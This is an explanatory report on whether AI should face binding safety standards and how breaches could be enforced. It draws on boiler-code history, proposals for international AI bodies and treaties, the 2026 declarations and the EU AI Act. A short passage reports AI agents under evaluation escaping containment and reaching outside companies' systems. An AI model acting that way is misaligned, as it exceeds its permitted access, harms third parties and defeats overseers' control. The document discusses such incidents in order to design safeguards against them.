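# Global safety standards for AI systems and legal accountability for breaking them

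## What a binding safety standard is and how it is enforced

A safety standard is a written requirement meant to keep the risk from a product, organisation or process at an acceptable level. Boilers, lifts and aircraft all have to meet such standards. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should have to meet them too, who would write them, and what should happen to a company that breaks them. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out multi-step tasks.

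A safety standard is binding only when a law or contract requires people to follow it, and it changes little unless someone checks compliance and breaches have consequences. A full regime therefore has six parts. A technical requirement sets out what must be true of the product or what its maker must do. A law obliges particular people to meet that requirement. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets the standard, by self-declaration, testing, audit or certification. Supervision is monitoring by a public authority after approval. Penalties apply to those who break the rule, and compensation goes to those who are harmed. Separate bodies usually handle these parts, and many regimes lack some of them. Steam boilers are a good first example because their regime gained the parts one at a time, which makes it fairly easy to see what each added.

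### How the boiler code became law

*A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a safety engineer of the State of California, reports some 13,000 to 14,000 serious boiler accidents a year in the early 1900s. These accidents included 300 to 400 violent explosions and killed 400 to 500 people a year. The explosion that changed the law happened on 20 March 1905 at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died.

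*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) is a detailed early account from The Locomotive, the magazine of the Hartford Steam Boiler company, which had insured the boiler and whose inspector had passed it less than three months before the explosion. Massachusetts law already required a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and releases steam if the water runs low. The boiler had one, and it had not melted. The likely cause was a crack inside a "lap joint", a seam where one steel plate overlaps another. Such a crack starts between the plates and gives no sign until it breaks through. Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could find one. The insurer had an interest in that conclusion, but two of the five were state inspectors. *The Grover Disaster*, by the local historian Canavan (2005), instead attributes the explosion to overwork, since the factory had added a fourth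 floor to a building whose boiler served three. That is hard to reconcile with the insurer's record that the boiler that exploded was the smaller of two and had stood idle since December.

Brockton had a legal requirement and a regular inspection, but neither addressed the defect. There was no rule about how to build the seam. The district attorney found no evidence of criminal responsibility and said that the person morally responsible was "the man who devised this particular type of boiler". Compensation came from a charitable relief fund under the city's mayor, which paid out nearly $105,000 by Canavan's account.

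A second shoe factory explosion followed in 1906, in the nearby city of Lynn, and the governor of Massachusetts demanded action. The state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional association. The rules were short. They capped the pressure in cast-iron boilers at 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

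Other states then wrote their own rules, which conflicted. For example, they required different factors of safety, meaning a boiler's bursting pressure divided by its maximum permitted operating pressure. For a lap-seam boiler more than twenty years old, Cook lists a factor of 6 in Massachusetts and 4.5 in Ohio. If such a boiler would burst at 540 pounds per square inch, it could run at 90 in Massachusetts and 120 in Ohio. A maker who sold across the country had to satisfy every state separately and stamp the boiler to prove it. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a single boiler with twenty-two stamps.

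ASME responded with a common code. According to ASME, its president proposed the work in 1911, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. The committee also included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. The first edition, published in 1915, had 114 small pages. Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted their own inspection rules. A Philadelphia engineer in boiler manufacturing attacked the whole effort as propaganda for state control of design.

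ASME had no power to make factories obey its code, so states had to supply that power. California's Industrial Accident Commission did so from January 1917, under a workmen's compensation law that let it set safety standards, and it printed the full ASME code in its own orders. Western boiler makers had feared that eastern firms would take their market, but Cook reports that the state's leading maker built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and that they were 30% cheaper. This is one firm over a short period, so it is weak evidence of how uniform rules affect an industry in general.

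Even with a uniform code, each state still had its own inspectors. In December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board, which examines inspectors and registers boilers. Its founder called it the "enforcement body" of the ASME committee, and its aims were "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". This came close to mutual recognition, in which one country (here, one state) accepts another's approvals or test results as its own. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 US states and every Canadian province have since adopted parts of the code by law.

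### Who does which job

The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00* adopts the 2019 edition of the ASME code for power boilers "by reference", which means that the regulation gives the document legal force without copying it out. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Accepted engineering practice and approved standards* likewise names the edition that the state adopts. Naming an edition serves a constitutional purpose, because it prevents private engineers from changing the law by revising their code. The drawback is that the law lags behind engineering practice until a public body adopts the revision.

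The Massachusetts General Court's (the state legislature's) *Section 8* prohibits running a covered boiler until an inspector has examined it and its certificate hangs in the boiler room. The General Court's *Section 9* prohibits exceeding the pressure written on that certificate. A state inspector makes the first inspection. After that, either a state inspector or an authorised one, often working for an insurer, examines the boiler every year. Insurers must send the state their reports within 14 days, so the regulator learns what private inspectors find. They must also report at once, with reasons, when they cancel or refuse cover.

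An inspector who finds a boiler dangerous takes down its certificate, and the boiler must stop running until the state issues a new certificate. The Massachusetts General Laws' *Violation of statutes or rules* adds a fine of $20 to $500, up to six months in prison, or both. A $500 fine would hardly trouble a factory owner, but a shutdown would, and the prison term might too.

The ASME code surely made boilers safer, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the code itself. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but it is judging its own work and gives no accident counts. Boiler technology also changed, as makers moved from rivets to welded seams and X-ray examination arrived in the 1930s.

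The same six jobs would exist for AI. A containment rule, for example, would impose a duty to keep AI agents under test from reaching outside systems without permission.

| Part of the regime | Boilers in Massachusetts | A containment rule for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirement | ASME's volunteer committees write the code | A definition of "outside system" and of "permission" |
| Law | The legislature passes a statute and a state board adopts the code | A statute that names who owes the duty |
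| Conformity assessment | State and insurers' inspectors examine the boiler | A check of the test environment before the agents run |
| Supervision | The state's chief inspector receives reports, and inspectors can remove a certificate | An authority that can read the logs and stop a test |
| Penalties | Inspectors shut the boiler down, and courts fine or imprison | A sanction large enough for a very rich company to notice |
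| Compensation | Workers' compensation and civil claims | A way for the owner of the outside system to recover its losses |

### Standards on products, organisations and processes

A pressure limit on a steel vessel is a product standard, and an inspector can check it by comparing the gauge reading with the limit. The AI equivalent is a limit on test results, such as a rule that agents may break out of a prescribed test environment in no more than one run in ten thousand. Compliance is easy to check once everybody accepts the test, but agreeing on a test that predicts behaviour outside the laboratory is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a steel vessel.

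Other standards apply to how an organisation manages itself. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, covers matters such as policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audit. A company could be certified under it and still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may do.

A process standard prescribes steps that people must carry out and document. The leading example for AI is a requirement to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case can take account of the particular system and its surroundings, which a fixed test limit cannot. But someone, such as a regulator or a third-party auditor, has to judge whether the argument is sound. A third-party auditor is a body independent of the developer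 that examines the developer's safety claims.

Boiler law mixes these types. Besides the pressure limit, Massachusetts requires an engineer in charge to sign a record book and to visit the plant daily unless the state approves another schedule. The type of rule affects how an inspector proves a violation. An inspector can prove excess pressure with a gauge and a missing procedure by showing that the required document is missing. Proving that a safety case is bad requires an expert opinion, which the developer will dispute.

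### Regulatory, civil and criminal accountability

Under regulatory accountability, a company answers to a public authority. The authority can order a repair, withdraw an approval or impose an administrative fine, usually without having to wait until someone gets hurt. Taking down a boiler certificate is one example of such enforcement.

In a civil case, a person who suffered harm sues another person or a company, and the usual remedy is money. A negligence claim succeeds only if the harm came from a failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the defendant pays whether or not it took care. After Brockton, The Locomotive reported no sign of carelessness by the engineer, and the experts thought the crack undetectable. On those facts a negligence claim would have had very little support, but under strict liability the defendant would still have had to pay the families.

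In criminal cases the state prosecutes, the burden of proof is higher, and a person can go to prison. Prosecutors often have to prove intent or recklessness, although for some safety offences they need only prove the forbidden act.

All three depend on attribution, which means legally assigning an act or harm to a particular person, company or state. A Massachusetts boiler certificate makes this almost trivial because it names the owner, manufacturer and insurer and carries the inspector's signature. An AI system has a developer, the company that trains the model (EU law says "provider"), and often a separate deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. When an agent does damage on a third company's computers, it can be unclear which of them is legally responsible.

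### Treaties, soft law and private standards

The strongest international instrument is a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it but normally binds companies only through the laws those states then pass. Soft law consists of international commitments that are not legally binding but that governments expect one another to follow. *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026) gives the example of the eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. One of them encourages developers to support international technical standards. A private standard is a document from a non-governmental body, as the ASME code was before any state adopted it.

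The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce private international standards. Their members are national standards organisations, which send experts to draft each standard and then vote on it. ISO and IEC decide what a company must do to truthfully claim that it meets one of their standards, but they cannot enter a company's offices, fine anyone or force a government to adopt a standard. Separate certification bodies issue certificates of compliance.

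Standards get their legal force from outside the bodies that write them. A customer can write a standard into a contract, a court can treat it as evidence of what reasonable care involves, and a legislature can build a law on it. The European Union uses harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Anyone who follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* makes the same distinction for AI agents: standards can settle how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, while governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the consequences of failure are.

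### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a July evaluation had escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error. Biometric Update points out that these incidents happened before the systems reached customers, so a rule that applied only at the point of sale would have come too late. Twenty-two leaders signed a call on 21 September for mandatory testing before release and for work towards an international institution, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December.

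No global AI safety standard with penalties exists, so the rules that bind frontier developers today are regional, national and state laws. The EU has its AI Act, South Korea an AI Basic Act, China a set of rules for particular uses, and California a law on frontier developers. New York's similar act takes effect in January 2027. Many of the duties in these laws begin at a threshold of training compute, capability, revenue or harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks share a core in which the developer writes and publishes a safety plan, assesses risks and reduces them. These requirements apply to organisations and processes, and none is as definite as a pressure limit. The US federal scheme for testing before release is voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report*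 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management for advanced AI was voluntary as well. Governments can still act without a global standard. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. There are five competing responses. Some governments and researchers want an international institution that sets safety standards and audits how states apply them. The European approach is to regulate AI through product-safety law, with technical standards supplying the detail. Several US states start with safety plans that developers write themselves, and supporters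 of this approach want outside auditors to check the plans. Others would replace detailed rules with liability and insurance, so that developers pay for the harm they cause and insurers price the risk. Opponents of binding global standards argue that governments should not adopt them now.

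## An international institution that sets standards and audits states

The main reason for wanting a global body is that AI systems can do harm in countries that have no control over the companies that built them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in November 2026 that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados has no frontier developer to inspect or license, so it depends on other countries' regulators, who do not answer to Barbadians and might have no law to enforce.

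Competition is also a problem. Suppose two countries host rival developers, and a containment rule would add a month to every round of testing. If both countries adopt the rule, neither developer falls behind. If only one country does, its developer loses a month, and its banks are still vulnerable to break-ins by agents from the other country. Both governments might want the rule and still refuse to go first. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of this kind of race to the bottom on safety standards. The fear of falling behind may be exaggerated. Californian boiler makers had it too, and the state's largest did well under the new code. But governments act on the fear whether or not it is justified.

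Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, write that several countries will probably have to take part in checking compliance, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Most countries could not staff a serious testing agency on their own, so a shared one would save them money and give them expertise they would otherwise lack.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

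*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The idea comes from the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

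The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues don't settle what the standards would contain, but they sketch one version based on licences. A developer would need a licence to train or release any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, for example 10^24 floating-point operations (the individual calculations performed during training). The developer would tell its national regulator in advance what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use, and either the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. The company itself would also need a licence, for which it would have to show good security and a record of compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need licences too, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

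The IAIO would next check whether each country had put the standards into its own law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. A country with no inspectors should fail this audit, even if its law fully meets the standards.

Participating countries would then ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips and models to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could be required to pass these trade laws to get its own certificate. International agreements usually fail when a violator has to be punished, because every country would rather leave the job to others. If the punishment is already in every participating country's domestic law, it happens by default unless countries organise to stop it.

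If a containment rule were in force and a developer's agents escaped from a badly built test environment and damaged a foreign company's servers, the developer's own regulator, not the IAIO, would be expected to fine the developer. It would do so under a national law that meets the IAIO's standard. If the regulator persistently failed to act, the IAIO could withdraw the country's certificate, and the trade restrictions would then apply to every AI company in the country.

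The IAIO would audit states rather than companies mainly to protect secrets. An inspector who can judge whether a frontier model is safe will probably learn how to build one, and governments will not let a rival's nationals learn that. If national regulators inspect the companies, they can act as a "firewall" between the companies and the IAIO. Small countries could still ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, though the home country would impose any penalty.

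Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall is incomplete. If a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a model that used to need 10^25 operations needs only 10^24, and a threshold set at 10^25 no longer covers it. The IAIO needs to know about such advances to keep its thresholds appropriate, but the developer's government may want to keep them secret. Trager and colleagues suggest briefing a few trusted officials, or letting a country recommend a standard without explaining why, but they expect neither to solve the problem fully.

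Another weakness is that withdrawing a certificate is a blunt penalty, because it punishes careful companies along with careless ones. Most countries also seem unlikely to give up American AI models because an auditor found fault with an American regulator. Trager and colleagues concede that if one or two large markets left the scheme, others might follow. The design therefore depends heavily on whether trade limits can influence countries that stay out.

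### A treaty that could pause a model

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and then wrote their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Like most of the proposals, it uses training compute as a first filter. The proposed thresholds in their review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses the highest of these to mark models with "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues would leave the choice of threshold to the AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models.

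Above the threshold, safety institutes or other public bodies would test a developer's model during development, with some access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the countries in the treaty would have to make sure that its development stopped. The treaty is conditional in that a developer can continue for as long as the institutes are convinced that the risk is acceptable.

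Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI, because they expect military agreements to be slow and difficult. Scholefield and colleagues want to cover military models as well, and they think the treaty can be effective only if both the United States and China join. Their treaty also intervenes more in individual companies, since it lets safety institutes trigger a pause. But countries would have to enforce the pause, and none of the listed provisions penalises a country that lets its developer ignore it. Scholefield and colleagues favour trade and a share in AI's benefits as incentives for joining, but their treaty includes neither.

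The pause also needs tests that people trust. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's own institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet "act as a 'certification' function". A government will surely raise this objection if its leading company is about to lose months of work.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for less detailed rules but stronger enforcement. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", limits that no developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A short list of prohibitions might be easier to negotiate than a full set of standards, because governments that disagree about acceptable risk may still agree to rule out a few outcomes that nobody wants. However, the call does not specify who would enforce the limits or how, and most of the disagreement is about those questions. In late November 2026 the UN was still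 asking countries to begin discussing a much softer framework, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

### What existing bodies can compel

Supporters of a global AI body usually cite aviation, nuclear power or finance as models. These models are quite different, but none lets an international official fine a company.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Article 38 lets a country depart from a standard it finds impracticable, provided that it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference. Article 33 discourages countries from doing this freely, because it obliges other countries to recognise a country's aircraft and pilot certificates only if that country's requirements meet the ICAO minimum. Other countries may therefore refuse aircraft from a country with lax rules.

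ICAO also audits countries on how well they oversee aviation. It cannot fine a country that does badly, but other countries can judge that country by the results. Trager and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration also runs its own assessments of foreign regulators. They want roughly the same division of labour for AI, with an international body publishing standards and findings and national governments controlling access to their markets.

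The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards for reactors. These are largely advisory, but they bind a country that writes them into its own law or agrees to follow them in return for the agency's help. The agency also visits nuclear sites to review documents and interview staff about their attitudes to safety. These visits result in advice.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards inspections, in which inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to make weapons. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Trager and colleagues consider that route too political and too slow for AI.

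Governments accepted nuclear safeguards because the countries with nuclear weapons had a strong common interest in stopping everyone else from getting them. Trager and colleagues see no such common interest in AI regulation, and they worry that some governments would use monitoring to learn about a rival's best companies. The nuclear analogy is therefore weakest for safeguards, the part people most want to copy. Reactor safety is a closer parallel to AI safety, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's role there is mostly to give advice.

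The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 without a treaty. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. They monitor the global financial system, make recommendations and review one another's progress. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so a recommendation affects a bank only after a national regulator has turned it into a rule. The advantage is that the board could start work quickly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything.

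| Body | Whom it checks | What it can require | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | National aviation regulators | Notice of any departure from a standard | Bad publicity, and other countries may refuse certificates |
| IAEA, reactor safety | Nuclear sites, when a country agrees | Little, unless the country has accepted the standards | Advice |
| IAEA, safeguards | Countries without nuclear weapons | Access for inspectors | A report to the Security Council |
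| Financial Stability Board | Its own members' financial rules | Nothing in law | Pressure from other members |
| IAIO (proposed) | National AI regulators | Nothing directly | Loss of the certificate and, through national laws, of trade |

### What governments asked for in 2026

None of the international texts of 2026 created a body with even ICAO's powers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders issued in September and the President of the Republic of Finland published, came closest to doing so. Norway and Finland led the call, and its first signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The list does not include penalties. The signatories addressed their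 demand for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. The call stayed open to other leaders, and by 20 November it had the backing of 32 countries and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, as relayed by the news aggregator Head Topics in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This role would be much more hands-on than that of the Financial Stability Board, which does not approve financial products before banks sell them. On 3 December Solomon said that it was urgent to set something up, but when reporters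 asked whether the board was confirmed, he did not answer directly and said, "We're working with our allies" (Global News, 2026).

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. Two weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

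All the signatories of the Paris declaration affirm "responsibility and accountability for all actors in the AI ecosystem", depending on each actor's role. They commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the declaration adds no standard of its own. The policy makers only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". The stated purpose is legal certainty for AI companies. This wording gives the owner of a hacked bank no right to sue anyone and does not indicate who would pay.

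The developers' promises are more concrete. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having mechanisms that shut down a model's operations, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment covers the stage at which the July escape happened, but it is weaker than a containment rule because a developer could keep it by shutting its agents down after they had reached somebody else's servers.

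The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content. But he said "it will never work" without "teeth" and regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards have not worked before.

The UN and Barbados held their summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need it. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according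 to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

This was an appeal rather than an agreement. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hoped for compatible national approaches, with comparable assessments and common terms, rather than a single model for every country. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to continue the effort.

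Much of the Bridgetown meeting was about access to AI. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to set up shared regional pools of computing power, and the hosts' closing call asked for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. A global agreement on safety standards will probably have to include help of this kind, because a country with no AI industry has little to gain from certification alone. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

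Macron's message to the summit came closest to proposing a sanction. He argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. This resembles the trade measure proposed by Trager and colleagues, but it would apply to companies rather than states. No government has yet put Macron's proposal into law.

### China's proposed body and the European convention

China has suggested its own global body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) mentions this body and calls for a global safety framework with the UN at its centre. The report was published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and its contributors include Chinese companies and institutes as well as foreign academics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the project's two leaders, also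 co-wrote the certification proposal with Trager.

Trager and colleagues would use export controls to deny advanced chips to uncertified countries. But the World Internet Conference's contributors complain that some countries already use export controls and "technological blockades" for strategic advantage, and that this zero-sum approach leaves less room for cooperation. A body that included China would have to give up denying chips as a way to enforce its standards, or else persuade Beijing that the controls weren't directed at China. The United States and China could discuss this in the official dialogue they agreed on in September, but that dialogue doesn't set standards.

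Scholefield and colleagues call the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, also opened the convention to countries outside Europe. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

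Even in countries that have ratified it, the convention does little to hold developers to account. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated. Governments must also address the risks from private companies' AI activities, but can choose how. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could dispute whether a test meets that condition if an agent escapes and breaks into a company's servers. Governments report to a conference of the parties on what they have done, and the convention sets no fines.

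### Whether audits work without penalties

The main objection is that states rarely give international bodies the power to punish them. Existing bodies fit this pattern, and the diplomats of 2026 left penalties out of every text. Scholefield and colleagues also cite statistical evidence from a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, whose title states that international treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". The treaties that did better tended to concern trade or finance and to contain enforcement mechanisms. If that pattern holds for AI, a body that only publishes standards will achieve less than its supporters hope.

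Supporters can reply that audits and publicity change conduct even when the auditor cannot punish anyone. In 2016, for example, ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern in the Kyrgyz Republic. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then trained the country's staff on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated training courses. Nobody imposed a fine, and ICAO later reported that the problem was resolved.

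Trager and colleagues also report that civil aviation had 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Aviation as a whole became much safer, but these figures provide almost no evidence about the effect of audits. ICAO began its universal safety audits only in 1999, and aircraft, navigation and training improved greatly between 1944 and 2019.

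The money-laundering figures are more useful because they cover a period when FATF was assessing countries. Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76% did in 2022. A country can adopt the recommended laws without stopping money laundering, so FATF separately assesses whether the laws work. FATF's influence also goes beyond publicity. It puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list, and banks and investors have reasons to be wary of listed countries.

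So audits can probably change what a government does when it wants help or needs foreign markets and banks, as the Kyrgyz Republic did. The United States and China are not in that position, at least not to the same degree, and many other countries depend on models sold by American and Chinese developers. A bad audit would therefore give Washington or Beijing much less reason to change anything.

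## Product-safety law backed by technical standards

A government with a large market can put pressure on foreign developers without their home countries' agreement. It can bar them from selling a product until they show it is safe, and take the product off the market later if it proves unsafe. The European Union does this with toys, lifts and medical devices. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies much the same method to AI.

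The legislature decides how much protection the public should get, experts write the technical detail, and a public authority removes products that fail. The work is divided this way because legislators are poor at writing test procedures and slow to revise them, and nobody elected engineers to decide how much risk other people should bear. The maker has to gather evidence of safety before it sells anything, whereas a lawsuit usually starts only after somebody gets hurt. A committee of engineers can also fill a gap in the rules, like the one about boiler seams in Brockton, without waiting for a new statute.

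Companies should benefit too, because one European standard replaces 27 national ones. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Mulrenan interviewed, argues that without clear rules companies work "in an uncharted liability landscape", and that this uncertainty may itself hold back innovation.

### From a legal goal to a CE mark

In 1985 the EU adopted the New Approach, under which laws would contain only "essential requirements" and European standards would supply the technical details. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 added common rules on certifiers, the CE mark and checks of products already on sale.

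The AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI alone. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sorts these into two groups: AI that works as a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, and AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Suppose a small company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, it is the provider of a high-risk system.

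Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements. The company must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system, make it keep logs, give customers instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The articles set no numerical thresholds for these requirements. If the software shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 equally qualified women, the women's rate is 85% of the men's. The Act requires the company to check its data for bias that is likely to lead to discrimination, and to take suitable measures against it, but no article sets a minimum ratio. The software would pass if the minimum were 80% but fail if it were 90%.

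Technical standards could settle questions like this. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, records that in May 2023 the European Commission asked two private bodies to write standards for the Act. These are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the committee's work. They can advise on the law but cannot vote.

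When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the original request. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026), which describes the same method in cybersecurity law, explains that a regulator treats a product that follows the standard as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they must prove that their own method is good enough.

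The Lyon company next carries out a conformity assessment. For recruitment software, it does this itself by checking its quality management and technical documents against the Act. Other products need a notified body, an independent certifier designated by a national government. These include many medical devices, and some biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Notified bodies have sometimes certified dangerous products, but they ensure that someone other than the provider reviews the evidence.

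The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. Signing the declaration makes the company legally responsible for its claim. No official has approved the software at this point, so the CE mark on recruitment software means only that the company declares the product lawful.

Afterwards, a national market surveillance authority can demand the documents, examine the software, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. If a rejected applicant complained about the gap between men and women, the authority could find a breach even though the company had followed a harmonised standard, but it would have to prove the breach.

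### Late standards and later deadlines

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the Lyon company, partly because the standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

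EN 18286 covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its work so that its systems comply. Following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The Lyon company's procedures would therefore be presumed to comply, but the presumption would not cover the bias or accuracy of its software. The standards that could provide a presumption on those points were still in preparation when CEN and CENELEC announced EN 18286.

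The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In its recitals, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late standards and to the slow creation of national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

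The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). If the committee is late again, the Lyon company will have to prove compliance without them. Products already on the market by the deadline come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The company could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and go on selling it to private employers without meeting the requirements, as long as it made no major changes to the design. This rewards companies for launching early and then avoiding major changes, even ones that would make the product safer.

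Amnesty International, Mulrenan reports, described the Commission's simplification proposals as "an unprecedented rollback of rights online". By contrast, Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, objected that industrial AI already had to meet rules for its own sector, and reportedly warned that he would favour investment in the United States and China. The final Omnibus law partly addresses Busch's complaint by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

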